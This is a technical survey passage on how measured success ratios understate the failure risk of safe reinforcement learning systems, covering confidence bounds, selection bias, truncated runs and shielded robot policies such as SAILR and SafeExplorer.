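Giving the true theory a small prior weight does little harm. If it started with a weight of 2^(−100), ruling out an equally weighted theory with a crash chance of 0.05 would take about 6,000 drives instead of 400. But a theory with no prior weight never gains any. If the true crash chance were 0.10, which isn't on the list, the weights would settle on 0.05, and the shield would keep allowing one trip even with more data. The failure probability would be 0.109, above the limit of 0.10.

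## Why measured success ratios misstate the risk

A designer who has neither transition probabilities nor a bound on a critic's error can still run the system many times and measure the success ratio, the share of test runs that reached safety or avoided failure. But this ratio comes from a limited sample, and the usual ways of collecting that sample tend to make it too high.

### What a clean test shows

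Suppose a system completes N independent runs without a failure. If its true failure probability were ε, the chance of this happening would be (1 − ε)^N, which shrinks as ε grows. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives an upper bound on the failure probability with 95% confidence. For 1,000 clean runs the bound is about 0.3%, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. The bound is roughly 3/N, so a designer who wants to show a failure probability below 0.0001 needs about 30,000 clean runs.

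For the rover, 99 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.0298 on the failure probability, which happens to equal the backup policy's true failure probability from "far". That policy would produce 99 clean runs in a row about 5% of the time. The confidence level means that any system whose true failure probability equals the bound has this same chance of passing the test by luck.

Cloete and colleagues derive the same bound from the scenario approach, a method in control theory that treats each test run as a randomly drawn scenario. If k of the N runs fail, the bound is the ε that solves

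β = Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N and the confidence is 1 − β. The right-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure probability is ε. In a test of 1,000 runs, one failure gives a bound of 0.47%, five give 1.05% and ten give 1.7%, all at 95% confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates this bound for policies whose inner workings are unknown, and approves a policy for use only if the bound is below a required limit.

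A small test is weak evidence of reliability, even when every trial succeeds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, gives the example of 20 successes in 20 trials. At 95% confidence, this result shows only that the success probability is at least 83.2%. The survey uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% chance of error between overestimates and underestimates. The one-sided formula above gives 86.1%.

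The textbook "Wald" interval estimates the margin of error from the observed ratio, so after a test with no failures it gives a failure probability of zero with no margin. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found that many tools for checking random systems by simulation rely on such approximations and give wrong intervals more often than their stated confidence allows. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval always has at least the stated confidence.

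Even the exact interval is unreliable if the tester decides when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose a policy fails with probability exactly 0.03, and a test is meant to show at 95% confidence that it fails no more often than that. The policy passes a planned test of 99 clean runs with probability 0.049. If the tester responds to a single failure by extending the test to 157 runs in total, enough for a bound of 0.03 with one failure, the policy has a second way to pass and its total probability of passing rises to 0.075. Budde and colleagues warn that stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough is unsound for a similar reason. The tester can avoid the problem by fixing the number of runs in advance or by dividing the allowed 5% error probability among the planned looks at the data.

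The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. Robot trials often share an operator, a floor or a battery, so one hidden fault can affect many of them. If a tester does 1,000 runs in ten sessions and the outcome depends entirely on the session, there are only ten independent observations, and the bound after a test with no failures is 26% instead of 0.3%.

The policy must stay fixed during the test. If the learner updates between runs, the runs come from a series of policies, and only a few may come from the last one. The test runs must also start in the same states as real runs, with the same frequencies.

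### Picking the winners

Suppose a designer has 100 recovery actions that each succeed with probability 0.90, tests each one 20 times, and approves those that succeed every time. The chance of a perfect record is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so about 12 actions pass. Together they have about 240 successes in 240 trials, but each still fails in 10% of uses on average. A run that relies on ten of them in turn has a 65% chance of at least one failure.

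This bias is called the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines one form of it as the selected option's estimate minus its true average, which is 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10 here. On average, the bias always makes selected options look better than they are, and it shrinks as the number of trials per option grows.

A confidence bound for each action doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the actions work with probability 85% instead. About four of the 100 now pass, each with a 95% lower bound of 86.1%, and all four bounds are wrong. The confidence level limits the share of wrong bounds among all the actions tested, but the designer keeps only the actions that passed.

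Researchers introduce the same bias when they save many versions of a policy during training, called checkpoints, and report the best result. Suppose 50 checkpoints each fail in 5% of runs, and each gets its own test of 100 runs. The best checkpoint will fail 0.9 times on average in its test, so it will look more than five times as safe as it is.

Researchers have good reason to save checkpoints, because a policy often gets worse during training. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found that the usual choices, the last policy or the best of those tested at intervals, can be much worse than the best policy training produced. They recommend selecting the policy with separate validation runs, within a limit on computation. They also note that many learning curves reuse training data to save effort, although earlier work had shown that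 this makes the estimates too optimistic.

The best measurements of the bias come from language models, where testing takes fewer resources than running a robot. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), taking each benchmark's best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed training budget added 1.7 to 2 points on average. Some of that gain may be real, since some checkpoints are better than others. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates real gain from bias by choosing a checkpoint on half of the questions, scoring it on both halves, and counting any extra gain on the half used for selection as bias. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that winners' reported scores were consistently too high compared with reference values from repeated simulation.

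### Stopping the clock too early

Suppose that in 100 runs, 90 reach safety by step 10 and the other 10 fail at step 200. A tester who stops every run at step 100 sees 90 safe arrivals and no failures. The tester then calculates a success ratio of 100% instead of the true 90%, whether they leave out the 10 unfinished runs or count them as successes.

The cautious choice is to count a run as a success only if it reached safety before it was stopped. Stopping early can then only lower the success ratio, because some unfinished runs might still have reached safety. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to test policies for tasks with no time limit, because a lower bound on the success probability calculated from shortened runs is still valid for the full task.

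To measure the probability of ever reaching safety exactly, a simulation must detect when a run's outcome can no longer change. Budde and colleagues point out that this means recognising when the system has entered a group of states it can't leave, as when the rover waits at "near" forever. A program can detect such groups, but it may need to store every state it has visited.

A shield that simulates only a few steps ahead makes the same error. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the example of a conveyor belt that ends in acid. A robot that looks two steps ahead detects no danger in stepping onto the belt, and by the time the acid is within two steps, it can't get off.

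### Failures that the record leaves out

Suppose a learned policy would crash in 30 of 100 runs on its own, and a backup policy prevents 29 of those crashes. The logged success ratio is 99%, which is correct for the two policies together but gives almost no information about the learned policy alone.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on simulated walking robots. The learned policy trains while a fixed recovery policy takes over whenever the robot's height or tilt leaves a safe region. A simulated Go1, a four-legged robot, fell about 830 times in 16 million training steps. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so this is at most about 0.05 falls per episode. When the researchers switched off the recovery policy after training, the robot fell 0.39 times per episode.

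The learner's own record can be misleading. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, explain that when a shield rejects unsafe actions, the learner receives no information about the rejections. It updates its policy as if it had chosen the safe actions itself, and may never find the best policy even if the shield is always right. Logging every proposed action and every intervention takes little effort and shows which actions the shield rejected.

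A recovery policy's success ratio can also miss failures, because it covers only the cases in which the recovery policy got control. Daneshmand and colleagues found this with Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. At each of several trigger distances, they tested a recovery policy from 200 states from which the robot nearly always fell within about 20 steps without intervention. The recovery policy prevented a fall in 96% to 99% of them. Yet training with this recovery policy available still produced 33,000 to 35,000 falls, compared with 38,000 without one.

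The problem was the trigger, which measured the robot's distance from a normal upright position. When the robot's height collapsed, that distance never rose above about 0.55, and during training the threshold for intervening rose past this value. Across all experiments with this trigger, 61% of falls happened in episodes where it never fired. The researchers then rescaled the distance so that it reaches 1 just as the robot falls. With the same recovery policy and the tightest setting of the new trigger, falls dropped to about 9,600, but the reward was 25% lower.

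The tighter trigger made the recovery policy's quality matter much more. A recovery policy that recovered from 72% of the test states led to about 120,000 falls, three times as many as training without a recovery policy, and the robot hardly learned to walk. A policy with a 72% success ratio can do worse than no recovery policy because the trigger also fires in many states where the learned policy might have kept its balance.

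### Critics that learn from their own estimates

Instead of counting complete runs, a critic can learn success probabilities one step at a time. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, use this approach to estimate V(x), the probability that a given policy reaches a target from state x before it enters a failure state. They record many steps, each as a state x and the next state x′, and give every step a target value:

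- 0 if x is a failure state;
- 1 if x is in the target set;
- the current estimate V(x′) otherwise.

The critic then moves its estimate towards the target value:

V(x) ← V(x) + α · (target − V(x)),

where α is a small step size. Averaged over many steps, this solves the equation for the success probability without knowing the transition probabilities. In practice a neural network stores V, and a second, slowly updated copy of it supplies the estimates V(x′), which makes the training more stable.

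Cutting off recorded runs is less harmful here than in a direct count, because the estimate at the last recorded state replaces the missing rest of the run. But that estimate may be wrong. Suppose the data contain only 20 of the rover's drives from "near" to the dock. The probability that all 20 succeed is 0.82, and if they do, the critic learns V(near) = 1 instead of 0.99. At "far" it then learns 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 instead of 0.9702. More data from "far" would not correct this, because the error is in V(near).

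Choosing between actions adds a second error. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 0.10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. A backup policy that takes the action with the lowest estimate will almost always choose one estimated at 0.05, half its true risk. This is the winner's curse again, and the critic's updates carry the underestimate back to every earlier state that leads to this one.

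Critics can also err in the cautious direction. Goodall and Belardinelli found they needed to train two critics because overestimates of future cost made their shield intervene too much. Fontanari and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case by training a critic for the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the value 0 for falls but no target with the value 1. The critic classified every state as unsafe, including the 23.6% of test states that were safe. When only the values at falls are fixed, V = 0 everywhere satisfies all the equations, just as a failure probability of 1 everywhere does when no states are known to be safe. Their method therefore needs a target set, and it assumes that every run eventually reaches either the target or a failure.

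With both in place, the critic was fairly accurate. The researchers simulated 4,000 runs from each of 1,000 states to check whether the critic correctly identified those with a success probability of at least 0.99. They ran the same check on a method that assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step. On the Hopper, this worst-case method missed about four percentage points more of the unsafe states than the critic did and raised more false alarms. In a simpler example with one state variable, it rejected every state outside the target, although most disturbances were small enough for the system to reach the target.

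However, the critic was tested on states reached by the same policy whose success it had learned to predict. In a shield, the critic must be accurate in the states where a different policy hands over control.

### When the starting states change

A recovery policy's success ratio depends on where it starts. If v(s) is the probability that it recovers from state s, and d(s) is the share of recoveries that start there, the ratio measures

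Σ d(s) · v(s).

v(s) depends on the backup policy, but the learned policy determines d(s). If 90% of the rover's test recoveries start at "near" and 10% at "far", the backup policy fails in 1.2% of them. If the deployed learned policy always hands over at "far", the same backup policy fails in 3.0%. Testing can also overstate the failure rate, because a cautious learned policy may hand over in easier states than the tester chose.

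Daneshmand and colleagues measured such a difference directly. They trained two policies with the same recovery policy and the same rule for triggering it. The only difference was that one, the full SafeExplorer version, also learned to imitate successful recoveries. They logged every state in which each policy left the safe region, restarted the simulator from each one, and counted how often the recovery policy finished without a fall.

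| Robot | Handovers, full version | Recovered | Handovers, without imitation | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged, moves in a plane) | 80,546 | 99.8% | 338,671 | 100.0% |
| Ant (four-legged) | 16,366 | 91.3% | 35,150 | 70.4% |
| Go1 (four-legged) | 94,212 | 97.0% | 255,881 | 97.4% |

On the Ant, the recovery policy's failure rate was more than three times as high when it took over from the version without imitation as when it took over from the version with imitation. The version without imitation also handed over twice as often, so it had about 10,400 failed recoveries, compared with 1,400 for the other version. On the other two robots, the starting states made almost no difference because the recovery policy worked well from nearly all of them.

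Each percentage comes from a single training run. With so many handovers, the sampling error within that run is at most half a percentage point, but another run of the same method might produce a policy that behaves differently. Handovers within a run may also be correlated. The experiment shows that one recovery policy can have very different success ratios, but not how much of the 21-point gap is due to the imitation.

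Testing the recovery policy from random positions would not have settled which figure to use. The recovery policy was trained on an Ant that always started face up with its joints in random positions, but a learned policy can also hand over an Ant lying on its back. The learned policy also keeps changing during training, so a ratio measured early may not apply later.

#### Aiming for 99% and observing less

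Fontanari and colleagues tested their critic as part of a shield. The Hopper had to move forward six metres without falling while random disturbances changed its speed. A fast learned policy, trained without disturbances, normally controlled it. The backup policy was slower but had been trained with disturbances. At each step the shield simulated several possible next states and averaged the critic's estimates of the backup policy's success. If the average was below 0.99, the backup policy took over.

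The researchers trained the critic on runs of the backup policy with disturbances of up to 0.15 metres per second. They tested the shield at this level, a lower one and a higher one, using 11 random seeds and 100 runs per seed for each test. They also ran the fast policy alone under the same disturbances.

| Largest disturbance (m/s) | Success with shield | Success without shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
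| 0.10 | 99.1% ± 1.6 | 97.1% ± 5.2 |
| 0.15 (as in training) | 97.2% ± 4.2 | 90.8% ± 7.7 |
| 0.20 | 91.0% ± 8.3 | 83.1% ± 10.0 |

The shield reduced falls at every disturbance level, but at the training level 2.8% of runs failed instead of the intended 1%. Fontanari and colleagues believe this happened because the critic's training states differed from the states the fast policy visited. This is plausible, because the critic was trained only on runs with the slower policy in control. At the highest level, the disturbances were also absent from its training.

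Another possible cause is that the shield applies its threshold separately at every step, so risk can add up as it does for the looping rover. Even a perfect critic therefore wouldn't guarantee 99% over a whole run. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Replaying the backup policy from the logged handover states, as Daneshmand and colleagues did, would show how much is due to the critic.

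Chance may also have contributed to the shortfalls. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between seeds. If every run at the training level had the same 97.2% chance of success, the standard deviation between groups of 100 runs would be about 1.6 points, but the measured value was 4.2. The runs within a seed were therefore probably not independent, so it is better to treat the sample size as 11 seeds than as 1,100 runs. On that basis, the shortfall of 1.8 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference. The shortfall of 8 points at the highest level is about 3.2 standard errors.

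### What the remedies cost

Fresh test runs remove the bias from selection. If the designer in the earlier example tests the 12 approved actions 20 more times each, about 24 of the 240 trials will fail, which puts the measured success rate close to the true rate of 90%. The choice of actions has to be final before the new test begins. On average, one or two of the 12 actions will succeed in all 20 new trials, and a designer who keeps only those is selecting again and needs another test.

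Estimating a success probability precisely takes many trials. Showing with 95% confidence that an action succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. Comparing two policies often takes more. According to *Physical AI*, reliably distinguishing success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials per policy. By the same formula, distinguishing failure rates of 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 per policy.

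The designer can instead use confidence bounds that hold for all candidate actions at once, so they remain valid whichever action is picked. By the union bound, giving each of 100 actions a 0.05% chance of error keeps the chance of any wrong bound to at most 5%. A perfect record in 20 trials then gives a lower bound of only 68% on the success probability, instead of 86%. Restoring the 86% bound takes 51 trials per action, or 5,100 in total instead of 2,000. The number of trials per action grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, but every action needs the extra trials, including those that turn out to be bad.

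*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) combines both remedies. It looks for the policy that uses the least communication between robots while still performing the task adequately. After a first selection, it tests the remaining candidates and a reference policy on the same new scenarios. A scenario counts as a gain if only the candidate succeeds and as a loss if only the reference does. Exact bounds on the probabilities of a gain and a loss, with a union bound to ensure they hold simultaneously, show whether a candidate could be more than five percentage points worse than the reference. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed because scenarios where both policies succeed or both fail don't affect the estimated difference.

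When the starting states change, the most direct remedy is to test the recovery policy from states that the mixed policy actually visits. This is easy in a simulator, which can log the handovers and run the recovery policy from each one. On a real robot, every test risks damage. If a handover happens once in ten runs, collecting 299 of them takes about 3,000 runs. The results apply only to the learned policy that produced the handovers, so a large update to that policy requires new tests. Testing the whole system also covers failures in which the trigger never fires, but a safe system rarely fails, so learning about the recovery policy this way takes even more runs.

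Recorded data alone can't replace these tests. *RACE* (2026) ranks robot checkpoints without running them, by comparing their actions with those in recorded successes. The rankings agree fairly well with real success, but the method can't predict whether a policy would recover from an error or what it would do in states that only its own actions would reach. *RACE* therefore recommends using the method to decide which checkpoints to test.

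Importance weighting reuses old tests by giving each one the weight

w(s) = (share of recoveries that will start at s) / (share of tests that started at s).

The weighted average of the results then estimates the success ratio for the new starting states. Suppose 90 of 100 rover tests started at "near" and 10 at "far", but in use the shares will be 10% and 90%. Each test from "near" gets a weight of 1/9 and each test from "far" a weight of 9. The estimate is correct on average, but the ten tests from "far" carry 90% of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is only about 12 tests. If no test had started at "far", weighting could not correct the estimate. The designer also has to know both sets of shares, which is difficult when the states are continuous.

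Weights can also correct for differences between two policies, but only if the policies behave similarly. Prinster and colleagues used such weights to make estimates from a safe policy's recorded actions. Daneshmand and colleagues calculated them for the learning updates of their walking robots, but the learned and recovery policies acted so differently that on the HalfCheetah the effective sample size never exceeded 0.5% of the recovery steps. Capping the largest weights keeps a few samples from dominating but brings back some of the bias. On the Ant, a policy trained with capped weights earned 40% less reward than one whose updates left out the recovery steps.

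## The learned policy's own risk once the backup is removed

Designers often want to train a policy with a backup and then use it without one. The backup may depend on a planner that takes too much computing power to run outside the laboratory, or on measurements that a real robot's sensors can't supply. But a policy that never failed while training with the backup can fail as soon as it acts alone, because its training data didn't include the consequences of the actions that the backup blocked.

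Suppose the rover earns a reward for every visit to "far", and its shield blocks exploring there. Whether the learned policy proposes to explore at "far" or drive home, the backup policy drives the rover home. Both proposals earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the safe one. If the learned policy ends up proposing to explore everywhere, the rover's probability of crashing within ten steps of leaving "near" is 0.096 with the shield on and 0.61 with it off, because without the shield the rover stays at "far" until it crashes.

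*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that a filter's guarantee covers only the corrected action, not the policy that proposed the original one. For policies that learn from recorded examples, its method alternates between training steps that improve task performance and blocks of steps that teach the policy to output the corrected actions itself. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead keeps the filter and trains robot policies to choose tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. This method depends on using the same filter during and after training.

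### SAILR ends the learner's run at each intervention

SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, aims for a policy that is safe both with its backup and without it. For each proposed action a in state s, the shield estimates the added risk

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ).

As before, A(s, a) compares taking action a and then following the backup policy μ with following μ immediately, but here Q estimates the discounted failure probability. If A(s, a) exceeds a threshold η, the backup policy takes over.

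A rule that limited Q(s, a) itself would block every action in a state from which the backup policy is bound to fail, even though intervening there achieves nothing. Under SAILR's rule, the learned policy can still try a different action there, so the backup policy only has to be safe from the start of a run, not from every state.

After an intervention, the backup policy steers the real system to safety, but in the learner's training data the blocked action leads to an absorbing state, with a single penalty of −1 and no reward afterwards. Ordinary steps give a reward between 0 and 1, and a failure state gives 0, so proposing a blocked action is worse for the learner than crashing. For the rover, proposing to explore at "far" now ends the recorded run with a penalty, while driving home lets it keep receiving rewards.

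Up to that point, the recorded run is exactly what the learned policy would have produced alone, so any standard learning algorithm can use the data. Wagener and colleagues used PPO.

### The condition on the risk estimate

The theorems require the estimate Q to be "σ-admissible". In every state that is not a failure state, Q must lie between 0 and γ, and every action must satisfy

Q(s, a) + σ ≥ γ · E[Q(s′, μ)],

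where s′ is the next state and Q is 1 on entering failure. With σ = 0, this is a discounted version of the averaging test for upper bounds from the first section, and any estimate that passes is at least the backup policy's true risk. A positive σ allows for some underestimation. The true risk can then exceed the estimate by up to σ/(1 − γ), because an error of σ can enter at every step.

The backup policy's exact risk is admissible with σ = 0. With several backup policies, the lowest of their estimates is also admissible, with σ equal to the largest of their σ values, provided that the shield then takes the action with the lowest estimate. Planning k steps ahead multiplies σ by γ^k, so with γ = 0.99, sixteen steps reduce it by only 15%. Replacing an admissible estimate with a learned one that is wrong by at most δ raises σ by (1 + γ)δ. A critic with an error of 0.001 everywhere therefore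 adds about 0.2 to the final bound, as in ProSh.

### The bound with the backup and the bound without it

For the shielded policy, whatever the learner proposes,

V(shielded) ≤ Q(start, μ) + min(σ + η, 2γ) / (1 − γ).

V is the discounted failure probability, and Q(start, μ) is the estimated risk of using the backup policy from the start. Each later step can add up to η because the shield allows that much, and up to σ because the estimate may be too low. The proof uses the performance difference lemma to add these amounts over the run. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the discounted number of steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The cap of 2γ matters only for very poor estimates or very high thresholds.

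The factor of 100 makes the bound very sensitive to η. The line of the proof just before the final simplification gives a better bound,

V(shielded) ≤ ((1 − γ) · Q(start, μ) + σ + η) / (1 − γ + σ + η),

for σ and η up to γ. It takes into account that a run that has already failed can't add more risk. The table applies both bounds to the rover at "near", with γ = 0.99 and an exact estimate. The last column gives the true discounted failure probability for the most dangerous learner that each threshold allows.

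| Threshold η | Published bound | Bound before simplification | True worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.0099 |
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

At η = 0.02, the shield allows a trip from "near", which adds 0.019, and blocks exploring at "far", which adds 0.096. The rover can then make trips forever, as it could under the other fixed thresholds.

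The second theorem covers the learned policy alone:

V(learner alone) ≤ Q(start, μ) + min(σ + η, 2γ) / (1 − γ) + ε.

Here ε is the learner's shortfall in the penalised training problem, meaning the difference between the best achievable total reward and its own. The proof has two parts. First, compare the same learned policy with and without its shield. Until it proposes a blocked action, the two systems behave identically. Every failure of the learner alone therefore either happens before any blocked proposal, in which case the shielded system would have failed too, or comes after one. So over any horizon,

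P(learner alone fails) ≤ P(shielded system fails) + P(learner proposes a blocked action).

Training has to make the last term small. If a policy proposes blocked actions with discounted probability P, replacing each one with an allowed action avoids the penalty and can't reduce the other rewards. The policy's total reward is therefore at least P below the best possible, so P is at most ε.

Total rewards can reach 100 when γ = 0.99, so to add only 0.01 to the bound on failure probability, the learned policy must come within 0.01 of the best total, or one part in 10,000 of the scale. Standard algorithms for neural networks don't certify that level of accuracy. A larger penalty relaxes the requirement, because a policy within ε of the best total adds ε divided by the size of the penalty to the bound, but it also makes the learning estimates noisier.

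The comparison between the two systems also suggests a test that needs no training theory. A designer can freeze the learned policy, leave the shield on to protect the system, and count the runs with a failure or an intervention. If 1,000 independent runs have neither, the learned policy alone fails in at most about 0.3% of such runs, with 95% confidence. The bound is weak if interventions are common, because it counts every blocked proposal as a failure even though many would have been harmless.

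SAILR also bounds the reward that the learner gives up. Compared with any other policy, its shortfall is at most

2/(1 − γ) × P(the other policy would trigger the shield) + ε,

where the probability is again a discounted one. If the best safe policy would trigger the shield with probability 0.01, the learner could lose up to 2 of a possible 100, plus ε.

### Every state needs an action that the shield allows

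The argument about replacing blocked actions fails if a state has no allowed action. Wagener and colleagues give an example with two routes, one that is safe and earns nothing, and another that earns a reward of 1 but leads to a state where the shield blocks every action. With a penalty of −1, the second route is worth 1 − γ, which is more than 0, so the best policy in the training problem takes it. The backup steps in every time during training, and once it is removed, the best policy always fails.

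A penalty of −2 would fix this example, but no finite penalty works for every problem, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives T steps later by a factor of γ^T. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of −100 that arrives 500 steps later counts for only −0.66, so the early reward still outweighs it.

SAILR's rule avoids this whenever η is at least 0 and the learner can choose the same actions as the backup policy. Q(s, μ) is an average over the backup policy's actions, so the lowest estimated risk of any action is never above it, and the shield allows the action with that risk. A limit on total risk does not guarantee that any action is allowed. For example, a limit of 0.02 would make the rover's shield block even the drive home from "far", whose risk is 0.0298.

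The learner must also be able to take the allowed action. If the backup is an external kill switch that the learned policy can't operate, the designer has to separately assume that the learner has an acceptable action wherever the switch might be needed.

### What happened when the shield came off

On two simulated robots, Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with CPO, a Lagrangian method, and a Lagrangian method with a conservative safety critic. A point robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5 but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line, so part of the circle was out of bounds. Its backup policy braked to a stop. The other robot, a two-legged half-cheetah, earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body between 0.4 and 1 units above the ground.

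On the point robot, all three versions of SAILR were safer than these methods, both during training and without the shield, and got higher reward. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training, and its reward afterwards was about the same as CPO's.

The half-cheetah tests included two kinds of shield. One used a planner that looked 16 steps ahead, and policies trained with it were consistently safe without it. The other predicted only the height after the next step. It allowed no violations during training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe on their own. Wagener and colleagues think the one-step shield sometimes left no allowed action, since by the time the next step looks dangerous, every option may lead out of bounds. Results from varying the penalty support this explanation. With the planner, any penalty above zero was enough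 to make the learner safe, whereas the one-step shield needed a relatively large one.

The planner shows why someone might want to remove the backup, since each training run with it took 24 hours on a 64-core server.

These results don't come from the numerical bounds. At the planner's threshold of 0.2, the published bound is above 20 even with a perfect risk estimate. The experiments also replaced the cost of 1 for failure with one that rises as the robot approaches the boundary, which makes the shield more cautious. When the point robot was trained with the original cost, only the version with an exact model was both safe in training and successful afterwards. A model that assumed half the robot's true mass led to growing numbers of violations and unstable learning.

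### SafeExplorer's gradient and the gap it leaves

SAILR throws away everything after an intervention. SafeExplorer, the method of Daneshmand and colleagues, keeps the whole run, including the part where the recovery policy is in control. Keeping that part biases the PPO update, because PPO makes actions that led to high returns more likely and assumes that the policy being updated chose them.

Importance weights are the usual correction, but they divide by the probability that the recovery policy would choose each action. A deterministic controller has no probability density to divide by. SafeExplorer's theorem avoids the division. Let J_mix be the expected return when the learned policy π acts inside a safe region and the recovery policy acts outside it. Its gradient with respect to the learned policy's parameters is

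∇J_mix = E[ return of the run × Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ],

where the sum covers only the steps inside the safe region.

As in the ratio-cap proof of Cloete and colleagues, changing the learned policy affects only the probabilities of its own actions, so the recovery policy's action probabilities drop out of the gradient. The recovery steps still affect the gradient through the return. The theorem requires a fixed recovery policy and a handover rule that depends only on the state, not on the proposed action.

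SAILR's recorded runs stop at the intervention, so they contain no recovery actions that could cause the bias from mixed runs, although Daneshmand and colleagues write that SAILR leaves this bias uncorrected. The drawback of stopping there is that SAILR loses the data from the rest of the run. SafeExplorer's full algorithm is itself biased, since it keeps PPO's usual approximations and adds a term for imitating successful recoveries.

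The gradient improves the return of the two policies together. That return can be high because the recovery policy keeps rescuing a poor learner. To relate it to J, the return of the learned policy alone, Daneshmand and colleagues prove that

|J − J_mix| ≤ 2 · r_max · β / (1 − γ)².

Here r_max is the largest absolute reward per step, and β is the discounted share of time that the learned policy, acting alone, would spend outside the safe region. The two systems can act differently only outside that region, where one different action can change the later return by up to 2 · r_max/(1 − γ). Summing these changes over the run gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

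The bound is vacuous unless β is below 1 − γ, because each return lies between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ), so the gap can never exceed 2 · r_max/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the learned policy must therefore spend less than 1% of its time outside the region. A per-step limit guarantees this only if it keeps the policy's chance of leaving the region below 0.0001 at each step.

The designer also cannot measure β during training, because the recovery policy takes over at the boundary. The designer can, however, observe the share of time that the recovery policy is in control. On the simulated Go1 robot, this was still about 5% after 16 million steps. If β were also 5%, the bound would be five times the largest possible gap.

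Even a small β wouldn't limit the number of falls, because the theorem compares the learner's return with the mixed policy's. The theorem holds for any bounded reward, so a designer could apply it to a reward of −1 for falling. But it would then compare the learner's falls with the mixed policy's, and SafeExplorer has no bound on the mixed policy's falls.

Tests with the recovery policy switched off gave mixed results. On the four-legged Ant, SafeExplorer's policies averaged a reward of 3,124 with 90 falls over the evaluation. The next-best variant of the method had a reward of 1,215 with 460 falls, and PPO trained without any recovery policy had a reward of 299 with 939 falls. Imitating successful recoveries seems to account for most of this advantage. On the Go1, SafeExplorer's policy earned more reward than the alternatives but less than it did with the recovery policy available, and it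 often fell. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore treat the recovery policy as permanent.

### A permissive filter costs no performance if it stays on

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference, 2026) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not permanently limit what the system can achieve. Such a limit would make keeping the backup a poor choice.

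Their theorem concerns the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system forever with certainty. A "perfect" filter changes an action only if that action could take the system out of this set. The theorem has three parts:

- The system never fails during training, whatever the learner proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place.
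- A policy within ε of the best total reward in the filtered environment is, when it runs through the same filter, safe and within ε of the best safe policy.

Treating the filter as part of the environment gives the learner an ordinary problem without safety constraints. A safe policy never proposes an action that the filter would change, so it earns the same reward with or without the filter. Any policy run through the filter is also safe. The best reward in the filtered environment therefore equals the best reward that a safe policy can earn.

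The theorem assumes that every run starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter don't change over time. Most importantly, it assumes a perfect filter, which requires knowing the exact boundary of the largest safe set. It also covers only zero risk. The extended version of the paper (2025) proves that outside the safe set, no policy whose choices depend only on the current state can avoid failure with probability 1. The rover's drive to the dock always carries some risk, so its safe set contains only the dock, and the theorem doesn't cover any useful trips. The theorem is consistent with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, which applies only when the allowed risk is above zero.

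The theorem does not guarantee that the learned policy is safe without the backup. The filtered environment gives a blocked proposal the same reward as the action that replaces it, so a policy can be optimal there while proposing a fatal action at every step. SAILR removes this equivalence by penalizing blocked proposals. Wagener and colleagues also show that SAILR loses no reward to interventions when the best policy never fails and the shield uses the exact lowest risk that any policy could achieve.

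Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated the backup policy until the car stopped, much like Bastani's shield, and had no violations in five training runs per task. The other relied on a learned safety estimate and had some violations, though fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. Neither filter was provably the most permissive, so the theorem doesn't guarantee these rewards.

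### A humanoid without a run-time filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) went further in *CBF-RL* by running a real robot without the filter. During training in simulation, a control barrier function corrects unsafe proposals, as in RLBUS. A reward term also favours proposals that need no correction, so the policy can learn to propose safe actions itself. In their tests, a policy trained with the filter but without this reward term did much worse once the filter was removed.

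The trained policies then ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid with no filter and no further training. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would make policies trained without CBF-RL fail. Removing the filter is attractive on a humanoid because the robot has limited computing power and its noisy sensors make the safety margin hard to calculate.

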